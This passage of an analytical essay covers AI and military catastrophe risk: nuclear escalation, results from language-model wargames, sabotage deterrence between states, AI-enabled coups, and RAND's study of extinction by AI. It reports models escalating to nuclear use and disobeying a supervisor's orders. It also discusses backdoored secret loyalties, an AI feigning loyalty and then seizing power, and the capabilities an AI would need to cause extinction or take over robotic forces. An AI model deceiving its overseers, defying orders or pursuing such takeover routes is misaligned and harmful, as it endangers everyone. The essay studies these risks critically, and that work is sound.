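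The arrangement becomes fragile if one side thinks it could lose its second-strike force. Suppose a government believes there is a probability *q* that its enemy is about to attack. A nuclear war would cost it *F* if it fired first and *S* if it fired second. Waiting costs nothing if no attack comes, so firing early reduces its expected losses only if

*q* > *F* / *S*.

With a secure second-strike force, it makes little difference who fires first, so *F* and *S* are almost equal and the government would have to be nearly certain of an attack before firing first. If firing first would halve its losses, it would only have to think an attack more likely than not. Each government also has more reason to expect an attack because it knows the other might reason this way. Leaders don't literally make this calculation, and it leaves out their horror of starting a nuclear war by mistake. But it explains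 why vulnerable nuclear weapons endanger their owner as well as its enemy.

In February 2026, more than 60 specialists met in Washington to discuss AI and nuclear risk. The Federation of American Scientists' summary of the meeting, *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Risks* (2026), warns that AI could help an attacker find hidden weapons and so pressure some countries to use theirs before losing them.

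A frightened government can take steps short of firing its missiles. It can disperse them, allow commanders to launch without further orders, or plan to launch as soon as its sensors indicate an attack. These steps make the weapons harder to destroy, but they also make a mistaken launch more likely.

### Bombers, radars and satellites with two jobs

Russian Tu-95 and American B-52 bombers can carry nuclear or conventional missiles. Early-warning satellites watch for a nuclear attack, but they also detect conventional missile launches. An enemy fighting a conventional war would have good reasons to destroy both the bombers and the satellites. The country that owned them would then have to guess whether the enemy only wanted to win the conventional war or was preparing a nuclear strike. Maas and colleagues use the term inadvertent escalation for a nuclear launch based on wrong information of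 this sort. In accidental escalation, by contrast, nobody makes a properly informed decision to launch.

The risk differs between countries. According to Maas and colleagues, China has land- and sea-based weapons that serve both nuclear and conventional missions, while Britain's nuclear command systems do not support conventional operations. In a war over Taiwan, an attack on Chinese missile bases could therefore destroy nuclear weapons even if the attacker wanted to avoid them.

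Russia and the United States have both tried to deter such attacks. In its published doctrine, Russia reserves the right to use nuclear weapons if an enemy attack on critical facilities disrupts its nuclear response. The 2018 US Nuclear Posture Review contained a similar warning about non-nuclear attacks on nuclear forces, their command systems or their warning sensors. These threats may discourage an enemy, but a leader who has made one might later feel obliged to carry it out.

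### Finding submarines and mobile missiles

Submarines are the most secure second-strike weapons because they are hard to find. Maas and colleagues suggest that better and cheaper naval drones could track them, which would make a first strike more attractive. Drones that waited near an enemy's nuclear forces could also look like preparation for an attack, even if they were only collecting information.

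An attacker would have to find nearly every submarine at about the same time, since a single American one can carry 20 missiles, each with several warheads. If an attacker has a probability *f* of finding each of *n* submarines at sea, and the searches are independent, then

chance of finding them all = *f*ⁿ.

Better submarine tracking threatens small nuclear forces long before it threatens large ones. If eight American nuclear-armed submarines were at sea, an attacker with a 50% chance of finding each one would find all eight about 0.4% of the time. Even a 90% chance for each would raise that to only 43%. These figures treat each search as independent, so they understate the risk, because a new sensor that found one submarine would probably find others. Even so, Britain is more exposed, because it normally keeps just one such submarine on patrol and its protection depends on that one staying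 hidden.

Mobile missiles on land may be more exposed. In the 1991 Gulf War, the US-led coalition could not confirm that its aircraft had destroyed any of Iraq's mobile Scud launchers. Satellites, drones and image-recognition software have improved enormously since. Some researchers whom Maas and colleagues cite thought that a shortage of reliable pictures of nuclear launchers would remain an obstacle to training such software. That objection seems weaker now that cheap drones can recognise vehicles, although finding a launcher in Siberia is much harder than recognising one in front of a camera.

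The technology can be dangerous even if it doesn't work. Maas and colleagues point out that a government might panic over abilities it wrongly believes its enemy has. Armed forces keep the performance of their sensors secret, so their enemies have to guess, and cautious planners tend to assume the worst.

### Hackers, false alarms and ten-minute decisions

An intruder in the command systems that connect sensors, leaders and weapons might only want to read messages, but the victim could not easily tell whether the intruder had also prepared to block a launch order. Even an attack on a conventional network could look like an attack on nuclear command if the two shared equipment. Maas and colleagues also describe catalytic escalation, in which a third party tricks two nuclear powers into fighting each other, perhaps by tampering with warning systems or spreading a convincing fake announcement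 during a crisis. In 2022 they found no evidence that states were systematically using AI-assisted cyber weapons, but AI has become much better at hacking since then.

Nuclear forces also depend on ordinary infrastructure. If an AI system managing a power grid or intelligence database failed at a critical moment, officers might lose information they needed and mistake the failure for sabotage.

Warning systems have given false alarms without any hacker or AI. On 26 September 1983, Soviet satellites detected what appeared to be a missile launch from the United States, and then four more. Stanislav Petrov, the officer on duty, had minutes to advise his superiors and told them it was a malfunction. He reasoned that a real first strike would involve far more than five missiles, and ground radars showed nothing. The satellites had picked up sunlight reflected off high clouds, which the system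 misidentified as the glow of rocket engines. Three weeks earlier, a Soviet fighter had shot down a Korean airliner with 269 people on board, and relations with Washington were at their worst in years.

People often credit Petrov with preventing a nuclear war. That may be too strong, because his superiors might well have waited for the radars too. But the timing mattered, as a simple calculation shows. If real attacks and false alarms occur at steady average rates, then

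chance that an alarm is real = attacks per year ÷ (attacks per year + false alarms per year).

Suppose the warning system produces one false alarm every ten years. If a real attack comes once in a thousand years, an alarm has about a 1% chance of being real. In a crisis bad enough to raise the rate of attack to one in ten years, the same alarm has a 50% chance, so officers have much more reason to believe it even though the equipment is the same. Officers can use a second, independent sensor to tell whether an alarm is real, so destroying a country's radars is dangerous even if its satellites still work.

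AI could help by combining data from many sensors, and some participants in the Washington meeting thought this could improve surveillance. But it could also make the problem worse. Nobody has a recording of a real nuclear attack to train the software on, and Petrov relied partly on his knowledge of how a sensible enemy would attack, which was not in the satellite data.

A missile takes about 30 minutes to fly between Russia and the United States, and one from a nearby submarine takes much less. After officers detect and assess an attack, a president might have ten minutes or less to respond. One participant in the meeting argued that the slowness of human diplomacy is useful because it gives both sides time to hold back. The Federation of American Scientists contrasts this with the Pentagon's strategy of adopting AI as fast as possible. The participants divided the possible uses of AI in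 nuclear forces into eight areas. They considered weapons research among the safer uses and advice to decision-makers potentially among the most dangerous.

Few governments seem to want a machine that launches nuclear missiles by itself. The Soviet Union came closest with a system called Perimeter. Once officers switched it on in a crisis, it could launch the country's missiles almost automatically, with a few people still involved, if it detected a nuclear attack and lost contact with the Kremlin. *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026) reports that seven of the nine nuclear-armed states have since said in some form that humans will keep control of decisions to use nuclear weapons. The exceptions are Israel and North Korea. These promises do not cover advice from machines, and a president with ten minutes to decide may have little choice but to trust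 the analysis on the screen.

### How nuclear powers have reacted to real attacks

In May 2024, Ukrainian drones damaged a large early-warning radar at Armavir in southern Russia. A few days later, Ukraine attacked another near Orsk, more than 1,000 kilometres from Ukrainian territory. Both belonged to the network that would detect a nuclear missile attack on Russia. An American official told the *Washington Post* that the United States was concerned about the attacks and that the radars had played no part in the war. A Ukrainian official replied that Russia used them to watch Ukrainian drones and missiles. Although they were on the same side, the two governments disagreed about whether a nuclear warning radar was also a legitimate conventional target.

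On 1 June 2025, Ukraine attacked several Russian air bases with 117 small, cheap drones. The bases held Tu-95 and Tu-22M3 bombers, which had been firing conventional missiles at Ukrainian cities but can also carry nuclear ones. Ukraine claimed to have hit 41 aircraft. American officials estimated that the drones had hit about 20 and destroyed about ten. No enemy had ever done as much damage to a nuclear power's bomber force in one day. Russia responded with large missile and drone attacks on Ukrainian cities, using only conventional weapons.

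The clearest case between two nuclear powers came a month earlier, during four days of fighting between India and Pakistan in May 2025. Indian missiles hit an air base in Rawalpindi, close to the headquarters that manages Pakistan's nuclear weapons. The two countries agreed to a ceasefire later the same day.

These cases show that nuclear powers don't automatically treat an attack on nuclear-capable equipment as the start of a nuclear war, even when their doctrine suggests they might. Russia's leaders apparently understood why Ukraine wanted to destroy the bombers and saw no advantage in a nuclear response. This is evidence against the most alarming version of the argument.

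However, none of the attacks put the victim's second-strike force in serious danger. Most of Russia's long-range nuclear warheads are on submarines and land-based missiles, so it could still destroy any enemy after losing ten bombers. Russia also didn't have to fear that Ukraine would follow up with a nuclear strike, because Ukraine has no nuclear weapons. If American missiles destroyed Chinese radars and mobile launchers during a war over Taiwan, China would have to consider that a nuclear strike might follow, and it has far fewer warheads than Russia.

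There are also only four cases. As with the proxy wars of the Cold War, a short record without disaster is weak evidence of safety, and these four attacks alone could not rule out even a 50% chance of nuclear retaliation each time. Nobody believes the risk was anywhere near that high, but that is because of what people know about Russian, Indian and Pakistani interests. Outsiders also don't know what orders the governments secretly gave their nuclear forces, so they can't tell how close any of these crises came to nuclear war.

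### What language models do in simulated crises

Since 2024, researchers have put language models, the kind of AI behind chatbots, in charge of imaginary countries. Rivera, Mukobi and colleagues ran 150 simulations for *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making* (2024), using five models now long out of date. In each simulation, copies of one model led eight countries for 14 simulated days and chose among 27 actions, from trade talks to a nuclear attack. Some simulations began peacefully, others with an invasion or a cyberattack.

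All five models escalated at first, and none de-escalated significantly later. GPT-4 and Claude 2.0 never used nuclear weapons. GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 used them in 0.13% to 0.21% of their actions, depending on the scenario. For GPT-3.5, whose eight countries together took more than 500 actions in a typical simulation, that is about one nuclear attack per simulated fortnight. The fifth model, GPT-4-Base, used nuclear weapons in about 7% of its actions, once with the explanation "We have it! Let's use it." It lacked the training that developers use to make models safer and more helpful.

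In *Nuclear Deployed!* (2025), Xu and colleagues ran 14,400 simulations with 12 newer models and found that better reasoning often increased the risk of catastrophic actions. Fujimoto and Benz note that some of the models launched nuclear strikes against a supervisor's orders.

The most widely reported results come from *AI Arms and Influence* (Payne, 2026). GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash played the leaders of two nuclear powers loosely based on the United States and the Soviet Union around 1960. Each pair of models played six games and each model played itself once, making 21 games and 329 turns. Every turn, both models assessed the situation, forecast the opponent's move, announced an intention and chose an action, which did not have to match the announcement. Neither could see the other's choice until both had moved.

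In 95% of the games, at least one side used battlefield nuclear weapons, and in 76% at least one threatened an all-out nuclear attack. All-out attacks occurred three times. Gemini chose one. In the other two, GPT-5.2 chose a lesser step, but a rule that simulated accidents raised its action to the maximum. The models could also make concessions, from a minimal one to complete surrender, but never did. When one side took a nuclear step, including a threat, the other reduced its level of escalation only 25% of the time.

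GPT-5.2 used nuclear weapons in 17% of its games without a time limit and in every game with one. Payne suggests that its training had made it reluctant to escalate but that the prospect of certain defeat overcame this reluctance. He describes the models as "sanguine about crossing the nuclear threshold" in Axios' *AI really likes using nuclear weapons in simulated war scenarios* (2026).

### How much of this comes from the rules of the game?

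Payne's rules rewarded escalation. Each turn, the side that took the more escalatory action gained territory in proportion to the gap between the two actions, and a large enough lead won the game. Nuclear fighting damaged both sides' forces, but mutual destruction occurred only if both sides chose all-out war in the same turn. A model that launched alone could therefore win, though it would have lost its cities against an opponent with a real second-strike force. The 95% figure therefore reflects partly the models' behaviour and partly the game's incentives. Payne acknowledged that 21 games were too few for reliable statistics on every point, and he expected newer models to soon replace the three he tested.

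*Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* (Touchent, 2026) tested nine models in a scenario where retaliation was impossible. The models advised a country with nuclear weapons in the last round of a contest against a country without any. The instructions did not mention civilians and said that the country's leaders expected to win. Five models launched in most or all of their runs under every condition, even when their country was already winning by a wide margin.

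The other four models sometimes did not launch, depending on the language. Claude Sonnet 4.6 launched in 40% of runs in English when it was already winning, but in none in Japanese. In a separate test of the same scenario, with the rest of the prompt in English, telling the model to write its analysis in English raised the launch rate from 40% to 93%, while telling it to write in Japanese produced a rate of 37%. Touchent suggests that Japanese writing about nuclear weapons, shaped by Hiroshima and Nagasaki, may explain the difference, but could not examine the models' training data. The jump from 40% to 93% matters at least as much as the effect of Japanese, because the instruction that caused it added no information about the crisis.

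Jensen and colleagues, at the Center for Strategic and International Studies and the company Scale AI, found far less nuclear use. They wrote 151 scenarios and varied them by country and wording. Eight models answered each version five times, which produced about 380,000 answers. In the scenarios about escalation, a model could do nothing, threaten or use conventional force, or threaten or use nuclear weapons. Each model chose to use nuclear weapons in less than 2% of its answers to these scenarios, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 never did. Nuclear threats were much more common, and together with nuclear use they made up 8% to 23% of answers, depending on the model.

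The answers were also inconsistent. All five runs agreed on only 43% of the escalation questions, and on 24% a model chose a nuclear option in some runs and a non-nuclear one in others. Models chose nuclear options in 31% of answers when they advised North Korea and about 10% when they advised the United States. This gap may reflect real differences in the countries' nuclear strategies rather than bias.

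*Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models* (Elbaum and Panter, 2025) argues that users can easily control the models' tendency to escalate. Elbaum and Panter repeated part of the experiment by Rivera and colleagues with a small model, Mistral-7B. When they added a short instruction to think about ways to de-escalate, the average escalation score fell by 57% and nuclear attacks disappeared. This is encouraging, but there had been only about six nuclear actions across ten simulations without the instruction, so their disappearance is weak evidence that it prevents them. The result also shows how much a few words can change a model's advice, and an official who wanted a tougher answer could add different words.

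| Experiment | Size | How often models used nuclear weapons |
|---|---|---|
| Rivera and colleagues | 150 simulations, five models | 0% to 0.21% of actions with safety training, about 7% without |
| Elbaum and Panter | Ten simulations per version, one model | About 0.25% of actions, or none with the de-escalation instruction |
| Payne | 21 games, three models | 95% of games |
| Touchent | About 3,200 decisions, nine models | 0% to 100% of decisions, depending on model, scenario and language |
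| Jensen and colleagues | About 380,000 answers, eight models | Less than 2% of answers about escalation |

The percentages are not directly comparable, because some count actions and others count whole games. A model that used nuclear weapons in 2% of its turns would do so at least once in about a third of 20-turn games. Even so, the rules and wording probably explain more of the difference than the counting method.

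These experiments can't predict what a government would do. Jensen and colleagues did not ask human experts the same questions, so their results can't show whether the models were more aggressive than people. Rivera and colleagues say that people in similar wargames tend to be more cautious than their models were, but that comparison comes from other studies. A real president would also have advisers, could ask for more information, and would fear for his family.

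The finding that holds up best against these objections is that a model's advice can change with the language used, a deadline or a second attempt at the same question. A staff with several days could ask the question in many ways and notice the disagreement, but one with ten minutes might ask only once. Rivera and colleagues also worry that officials will come to rely on such advice and follow it with little thought, in which case a promise to keep humans in control would mean less than it seems to.

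### Should states threaten to sabotage each other's AI?

In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety, former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, then head of Scale AI, proposed a form of deterrence for AI. They argued that a country with a large enough lead in AI could dominate all the others, perhaps by making their nuclear weapons useless. Rivals would therefore sabotage any project that seemed close to such a lead. They might begin with spying and covert cyberattacks on the computers that train a model, and go as far as bombing data centres. If every country expected this, none would try to race ahead. *Superintelligence Strategy* calls this arrangement Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, by analogy with mutual assured destruction, and argues that something like it already exists. To make deterrence more stable, the paper suggests that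 governments tell each other clearly how they would respond and build data centres away from cities.

The proposal has some advantages. It does not require countries to trust each other or sign a treaty, and a cyberattack could ruin a training run without killing anyone. The Stuxnet worm damaged Iran's nuclear programme without starting a war. Large AI projects are also easy to find, because they need huge buildings full of specialised chips and a lot of electricity.

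The analogy between sabotaging a rival's AI project and nuclear deterrence is weak because the saboteur has to act on less information. Under mutual assured destruction, a country needs to retaliate only after a nuclear attack, which is hard to miss. Sabotage has to come before the rival's AI is finished, when nobody knows how powerful it will be. The attacker would have to judge from incomplete intelligence whether a project was a commercial product or an attempt at world domination, and a wrong guess could mean bombing another country's companies needlessly.

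Barnett and Scher (2025) examine a similar scenario in *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, written for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. They expect threats of sabotage to slow AI development and reduce the risk that terrorists obtain dangerous AI models, but they rate the risk of war as high. They rate it as medium if governments mostly leave AI companies alone and low if countries agree on a way to halt AI development together. Barnett and Scher favour a halt, and their ratings are judgements rather than the results of a model.

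Their argument about stability is more useful than the ratings. Security at AI companies would have to be strong enough to keep out terrorists and criminals, but weak enough for foreign governments to monitor and sabotage the companies' work. Each government would have to tolerate spies in its most valuable industry. If researchers found a way to train powerful models with far fewer chips, projects would be easier to hide and the threat of sabotage would no longer be an effective deterrent. A government that expected this might decide to attack while it still could.

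This is the same pressure to fire early that vulnerable nuclear weapons create. In the earlier formula, *q* becomes the chance that a rival's AI will soon leave a country defenceless, *F* the harm from attacking the project now, and *S* the harm from having waited. If leaders believe *S* means losing their country's independence, even a modest *q* could seem to justify an attack.

There is also little historical reason to think such attacks would stay limited. Israel bombed reactors in Iraq in 1981 and Syria in 2007, and Israel and the United States bombed Iranian nuclear sites in 2025, but none of the countries attacked had nuclear weapons. No state has bombed a nuclear-armed rival's weapons programme to stop it from growing, although American officials considered attacking China's before its first test in 1964 and Soviet officials raised the idea again in 1969. The leading AI projects are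 in the United States and China, so a strike on any of their main data centres would be an attack on the territory of a nuclear power. Iran's drone strikes on Amazon data centres in the Gulf are a weak precedent, because Iran was already at war and hit buildings in countries without nuclear weapons.

Covert sabotage would be less dangerous than bombing, and governments will probably attempt it whether or not anyone calls it deterrence. Threatening to bomb a data centre if sabotage fails adds to the danger. The threat would slow a rival down only if the rival believed it, and a government that felt bound to carry it out could start a war in which radars, satellites and nuclear command systems become targets.

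## Could a ruler, an intruder or an AI turn robotic forces on humanity?

A robotic army could be a danger even without a war between states. A government might turn it on its own people, or a hacker or an AI might seize one that somebody else had built. Human soldiers can hinder coups and repression by refusing orders, deserting or changing sides. Machines that obey whoever controls them remove much of that obstacle. Causing human extinction would be much harder, because someone or something would have to keep the machines running after most of the people who build and repair them had died.

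### What soldiers can refuse to do

In August 1991, senior Soviet officials tried to seize power in Moscow. The KGB's Alpha unit declined to storm the parliament building where Boris Yeltsin was leading the resistance, and the coup collapsed within three days. In December 1989, Romania's army changed sides after days of shooting at protesters, and the dictator Nicolae Ceaușescu lost power at once. *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), a paper by the research group Forethought, describes people's reluctance to follow illegal or unethical orders as a crucial check on power.

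Human soldiers can refuse orders to kill civilians, but this check often fails. In 1989 a Chinese general, Xu Qinxian, refused to lead his troops against protesters in Beijing. The government imprisoned him and sent other units, which killed hundreds of people and perhaps thousands. In July 1942 the commander of a German police battalion told his roughly 500 men that they could opt out of a massacre of Jews in the Polish village of Józefów. According to the historian Christopher Browning, only about a dozen did so at first.

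Refusal is most likely to matter when an order needs the cooperation of many people. If each of *n* commanders has a probability *r* of refusing, and they decide independently, then

chance that at least one refuses = 1 − (1 − *r*)ⁿ.

A robotic force cuts the number of people who have to agree to a ruler's orders. With *r* at 10%, a ruler who needs 20 commanders has an 88% chance of meeting at least one refusal, compared with 27% for a ruler who needs only three. But real soldiers watch what others do, so refusals tend to cluster, and Xu's case shows that a single refusal may change nothing.

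Replacing soldiers with machines also removes potential witnesses to war crimes. The My Lai massacre of 1968 became public largely because an American soldier heard about it from men who had been there and wrote to Congress. Simmons-Edler and colleagues warn that having fewer people on the battlefield makes war crimes easier to hide from the public and civilian leaders. Machines could record everything they do, but the government that gave the orders would probably own the recordings.

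Engineers might try to build machines that refuse illegal orders. Aguirre points out that such a weapon might also disobey a proper order, including an order to stop, while one that cannot disobey removes a barrier to atrocities. Armed forces will probably prefer obedience, because commanders can see the problems with a disobedient weapon in every exercise, whereas the harm from an obedient one appears only when somebody gives a criminal order.

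For now, drones weaken this check but don't remove it. Nearly all drones used in Ukraine still have a pilot, and even an autonomous drone needs people to charge it, arm it and take it to the launch site.

### A ruler with a robotic army

Forethought's main concern is a coup by a head of state, a military commander or the head of an AI company. A president might insist, as commander-in-chief, that military robots obey him. In one scenario, an army buys robots in a hurry during a confrontation with a rival power and trains them to follow both the law and the head of state. Nobody settles which takes priority, so the robots carry out some of the head of state's illegal orders.

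The developer of the robots might instead make them secretly loyal to itself. They would pass the army's tests and behave normally until the developer told them to act. Researchers have already trained language models to hide an aim until they receive a certain signal, though Forethought judged in 2025 that such deception was still basic and easy to discover. Secret loyalties could become harder to find if AI systems took over most of the research at an AI company. The head of the company could then tell one generation of AI to build the same loyalty into the next, and no employee would need to know.

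A small group with much better hacking tools than anyone else could also take over an army's robots, or build its own force in automated factories. Secret armies have been almost impossible until now because they need so many recruits and workers, any of whom might talk.

More than 200 coups succeeded between 1950 and 2010, and some needed only a few battalions because the rest of the army stayed out. Forethought concludes that a coup using robots could become possible before an army is fully automated. This seems right, but the units that stayed out of those coups often did so because they expected the plotters to win or had some sympathy with them. Soldiers might be less willing to stand aside for a few hundred robots controlled by one person.

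The technology in these scenarios is also far beyond anything that existed when Forethought published them in April 2025. The scenarios assume AI that surpasses the best human experts at weapons design, strategy and hacking, and robots that can fully replace soldiers. Small drones can kill people in a square, but they can't search a ministry, guard prisoners or collect taxes, so a ruler who relied on today's drones would still need a loyal police force.

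Repression is easier than a coup, because a ruler already in office mainly has to keep opponents from organising. AI could help by reading messages and recognising faces, work that used to take huge numbers of informers, and armed drones could make it too dangerous to gather in the street. Strikes would lose much of their force if machines could do the strikers' work. Forethought compares this with the "resource curse", in which governments that live on oil money depend less on taxpayers and so have less reason to listen to them. Aguirre expects autonomous weapons to make it easier for states to attack their own citizens, but thinks it is unclear whether those states would become more or less stable.

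Governments have killed on an enormous scale without robots. The Khmer Rouge caused the deaths of between 1.5 and 2 million Cambodians from 1975 to 1979, around a fifth of the population or more, with a poorly equipped human army. Robots would matter more for how long such a government could last. Vietnam ended the killing by invading, but Forethought fears that very rapid progress in AI could make one country so dominant that no outsider could intervene, and that a ruler who took control there could use AI to stay in power indefinitely.

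Such a ruler could cause a global catastrophe, for example by exterminating several peoples in different regions. Extinction is much less likely, because the ruler and his supporters want to live. The main exception is a ruler who is wrong about whom his machines obey. Forethought points out that an AI that only pretends to share his aims might help him take power and later keep it for itself.

### Hijacked fleets and faulty updates

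Turchin suggests that hackers could take over a centrally controlled robotic army, along with civilian machines such as self-driving cars. They would not have to build an army or win anyone's loyalty. Turchin also suggests that somebody could launch the army by accident, much as false alarms have nearly led to nuclear missile launches.

In *Averting a Robot Catastrophe*, a report for RAND, an American research organisation, Vermeer, Bonds and colleagues (2025) examined this danger from civilian robots but not from those that states build for war. They counted drones, self-driving vehicles and mobile robots, and found that these would far outnumber the civilian and military staff of the US federal government. Because many robots of the same make run the same software, one flaw could let an attacker command all of them. Millions of robots might be "a software update away" from obeying an enemy.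 The attacker could be a foreign state or an AI acting on its own.

Most of today's robots could not do much harm in the wrong hands. A machine that moves shelves around a warehouse is dangerous only to people in the warehouse. Vermeer and colleagues worry mainly about future robots that can move almost anywhere, handle objects with skill and carry enough computing power for an advanced AI. They expect the benefits of robots to outweigh the risks in most settings, and recommend that manufacturers build specialised machines where possible.

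The record of intrusions into military drones is mildly reassuring. In 2009 American officials discovered that insurgents in Iraq had used cheap commercial software to record unencrypted video from Predator drones, but there was no sign that the insurgents could steer the aircraft. An autonomous drone without a radio link is harder still to hijack in flight. But its owner can't call it back either, so if an intruder changed its software before take-off, the owner would have no way to stop it remotely.

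Physical constraints also protect a fleet. Armies keep many of their drones in crates, without charged batteries or explosives. A hacker can corrupt such a drone's software, but people would still have to unpack, charge and arm it before it could attack. An attacker could seize a large force that was ready to attack at once only if its owner had left it armed, charged and connected, which some armies may do if they expect a surprise attack.

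A faulty update is more likely than a hijacking, but it would probably do less harm. A CrowdStrike update crashed millions of computers in 2024, and most software faults would likewise ground a drone fleet. The dangerous faults would affect how weapons recognise targets. During the invasion of Iraq in 2003, American Patriot batteries shot down a British jet and an American one, killing three airmen. In the British case, the system had mistaken the aircraft for a missile, and the crew had very little time to question it. A similar error in thousands of autonomous drones could kill many people before anyone understood what was happening, though the attacks would end when the drones ran out of power or ammunition.

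One protection is to buy software from several suppliers, which Forethought recommends as a defence against secret loyalties. Suppose an intruder has a 30% chance of breaking into any one supplier's drones. If a single supplier provides the whole fleet, there is a 30% chance of losing all of it. With four unrelated suppliers, the chance of losing everything falls to 0.8%, but the chance of losing at least one part rises to 76%. Using several suppliers therefore helps only if the loyal drones can stop the stolen ones. A quarter of an army might be enough for a coup, though an attack on humanity would need nearly all of the world's arsenals.

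### An army that an AI could borrow

Turchin thinks an AI that tried to take over the world might lack the time or ability to invent its own means of doing so, and would then use whatever military machines already existed. He disagrees with the philosopher Nick Bostrom and the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky, who have both described a stronger AI, a superintelligence far more capable than any human being, that invents its own means of takeover.

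Turchin adds that a standing robotic army would make it much simpler for a computer to kill everyone. An AI would need only a short program that tells each machine to find a human being, kill them and repeat, rather than having to design weapons, get them made and deliver them against human opposition. A virus could carry that program, so the attacker would not have to be superintelligent, or even understand what it was doing. He concludes that the danger from drones and the danger from advanced AI are not really separate.

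The argument is right that the program would be simple, but the army would be hard to build. An instruction to find human beings takes one line of code, but carrying it out worldwide would require machines that can reach every valley and island, recharge there and replace their losses. No army has such a force, and the cost of a swarm built for mass killing gives governments little reason to create one. An AI that took over all the world's drones in 2026 would have several million short-range machines, most of them in or near Russia and Ukraine, and many would need a pilot. It could kill a very large number of people in that region but hardly anyone in a distant country such as Brazil.

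Turchin imagines governments building a much larger robotic force to dominate the world or to hunt terrorists in every failed state. These robots would need to operate anywhere and act as police. That army would be far more useful to a hostile AI than a stockpile of quadcopters, because the governments would already have solved the problems of range, supply and repair.

### RAND's study of extinction by AI

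RAND published the most systematic study of whether an AI could kill everyone, *On the Extinction Risk from Artificial Intelligence*, in May 2025. Michael Vermeer, who proposed the project and worked on it with an engineer and a mathematician, explains it in Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?* The team asked whether an AI could cause complete human extinction, not whether it would want to.

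One group of researchers hypothesized that nobody could describe a scenario in which AI is conclusively an extinction threat, because humans are too adaptable, numerous and widely spread. They then tried to disprove this by working out how an AI might use nuclear weapons, pathogens or changes to the climate.

**Nuclear weapons** would probably not be enough for an AI to cause human extinction. Even if it launched all of the world's more than 12,000 warheads, the team expected some people to survive the explosions, fallout and nuclear winter. There are too few warheads to hit everyone or contaminate all farmland, and the fires would produce less ash than the asteroid impact that killed the dinosaurs. The team considered AI in nuclear command, AI that deceives leaders and AI that breaks into launch systems, and found no plausible way for any of these to cause extinction.

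The findings on pathogens were less certain. Even a disease that killed 99.99% of people would leave enough survivors for the species to recover. Vermeer writes that a more lethal attack is probably possible and calls this a plausible extinction threat. According to quotations from the study in The Sociable's *RAND wargames to see if AI could wipe out humanity* (2025), the team was more cautious: it could not determine whether extinction was likely but could not rule it out. The main obstacle is that some communities would cut themselves off, so the AI would have to reach them afterwards. It would need human helpers or very capable robots to do this, while the power stations and data centres it ran on would almost certainly be shutting down.

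**Potent greenhouse gases** came closest to refuting the hypothesis. The team did not expect ordinary global warming to cause extinction, since people could move towards the poles. But some industrial gases trap far more heat than carbon dioxide and remain in the air for hundreds or thousands of years. A few hundred million tonnes, less than the mass of plastic the world makes in a year, could leave nowhere on Earth habitable. The team called this a true extinction threat and "a potential falsification of our hypothesis", but was unsure what an AI would contribute. Even spread over ten years, production would have to reach tens of millions of tonnes a year, which would be very hard to hide from other governments.

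The team concluded that extinction was not plausible in any of the three cases unless somebody was deliberately trying to cause it. An AI would need four things:

- the aim of causing extinction;
- control of the physical systems involved, such as factories or missile launchers;
- the ability to persuade people to help, or to hide its actions from them;
- the ability to carry on without people to maintain it.

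Vermeer expects an AI that lacked any one of these to fail. He thinks somebody could plausibly build one with all four, perhaps without meaning to. He still opposes a halt to AI development, because people value its benefits and the danger is very uncertain. That is a judgement about which risks are worth taking, and the study's calculations don't settle it.

The study's findings apply only to the three technologies it examined, which did not include autonomous drones. The study acknowledges that an attacker might combine several methods, and that survivors of one disaster would be more vulnerable to the next.

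### Do drones meet the four requirements?

The requirement for a deliberate aim seems to apply to drones as well. A faulty command might make a fleet attack people, and Turchin's route to extinction includes such an accident. But drones that attacked by mistake would stop when their batteries ran down. For the attack to continue, something would have to decide to recharge them, build more and send them to places the war had never reached.

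Drones would help an AI most by giving it control of physical systems. A pathogen or gas has to be produced in a laboratory or chemical plant before it can hurt anyone, whereas an autonomous weapon is already a computer attached to a means of killing. An AI that broke into the computer would also control the weapon, if someone had left it armed. To keep a fleet in action, the AI would also need ships, charging stations and factories.

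An AI that planned to attack humanity with drones would have less to hide than one that planned to use greenhouse gases. To produce the gases, it would have to hide the purpose of a huge industry for years. Governments build drones openly for their own reasons, so the AI would have to hide only its intention to take them over. Once the attack began, though, everyone would know, and armies would start to destroy the drones and the data centres.

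The last requirement is by far the hardest to meet. Recharging and replacing small drones requires mines, chip factories, power stations and transport, all of which depend on millions of workers. An AI that killed those workers would soon lose its drones, and then the computers it ran on. It would first need an economy in which robots did all of this work, including repairing other robots, and no country has one.

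### Would an AI have to hurry?

The Existential Risk Observatory, which campaigns on threats to human survival, replied to RAND that an AI would not need to kill everyone in one attack, because it could first gain lasting control and then cause extinction by any method, over any length of time. Gaining control might not require many deaths. In May 1940 the Netherlands, which had nine million inhabitants, surrendered after German bombers killed about 1,150 people in Rotterdam, or about one in every 8,000 of the country's inhabitants. The Observatory also objected that RAND gave no reason why an advanced AI would limit itself to three methods.

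Dutch history supports part of this argument. After the surrender, the occupiers used the country's own population registers, officials and police to deport its Jews, and about 102,000 of roughly 140,000 died. They did not need to overcome armed resistance because they had already defeated the army. But the bombing of Rotterdam did not win control by itself, since German troops had already been fighting in the country for days. Germany also lost that control five years later, when its enemies defeated it. The Observatory's case therefore depends on irreversible control, and Rotterdam is not an example of that.

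Time would make a great difference if an AI had such control. Suppose its machines find and kill a share *r* of the surviving population every year, while births would otherwise increase that population by a share *g*. After *t* years,

survivors = *N* × [(1 − *r*) × (1 + *g*)]ᵗ,

where *N* is the population at the start. With *g* at 2%, machines that found half of the survivors each year would reduce 8.3 billion people to 5,000 in about 21 years. At 10% a year it would take about 167 years. If they found less than about 2% a year, the population would grow. A slow search could therefore succeed where a sudden attack would fail, as long as it outpaced births and the machines kept working for decades or centuries.

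This only partly answers RAND's strongest objection. The AI would still have to operate without people, but it could prepare while they were alive. It could make them build automated mines and factories, or wait, since companies have commercial reasons to build those. The Observatory is right that RAND tested the harder task of killing everyone with the means available. But the Observatory has not shown how an AI would gain permanent control, and most of the argument now depends on that step.

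### What AI agents did outside their tests in 2026

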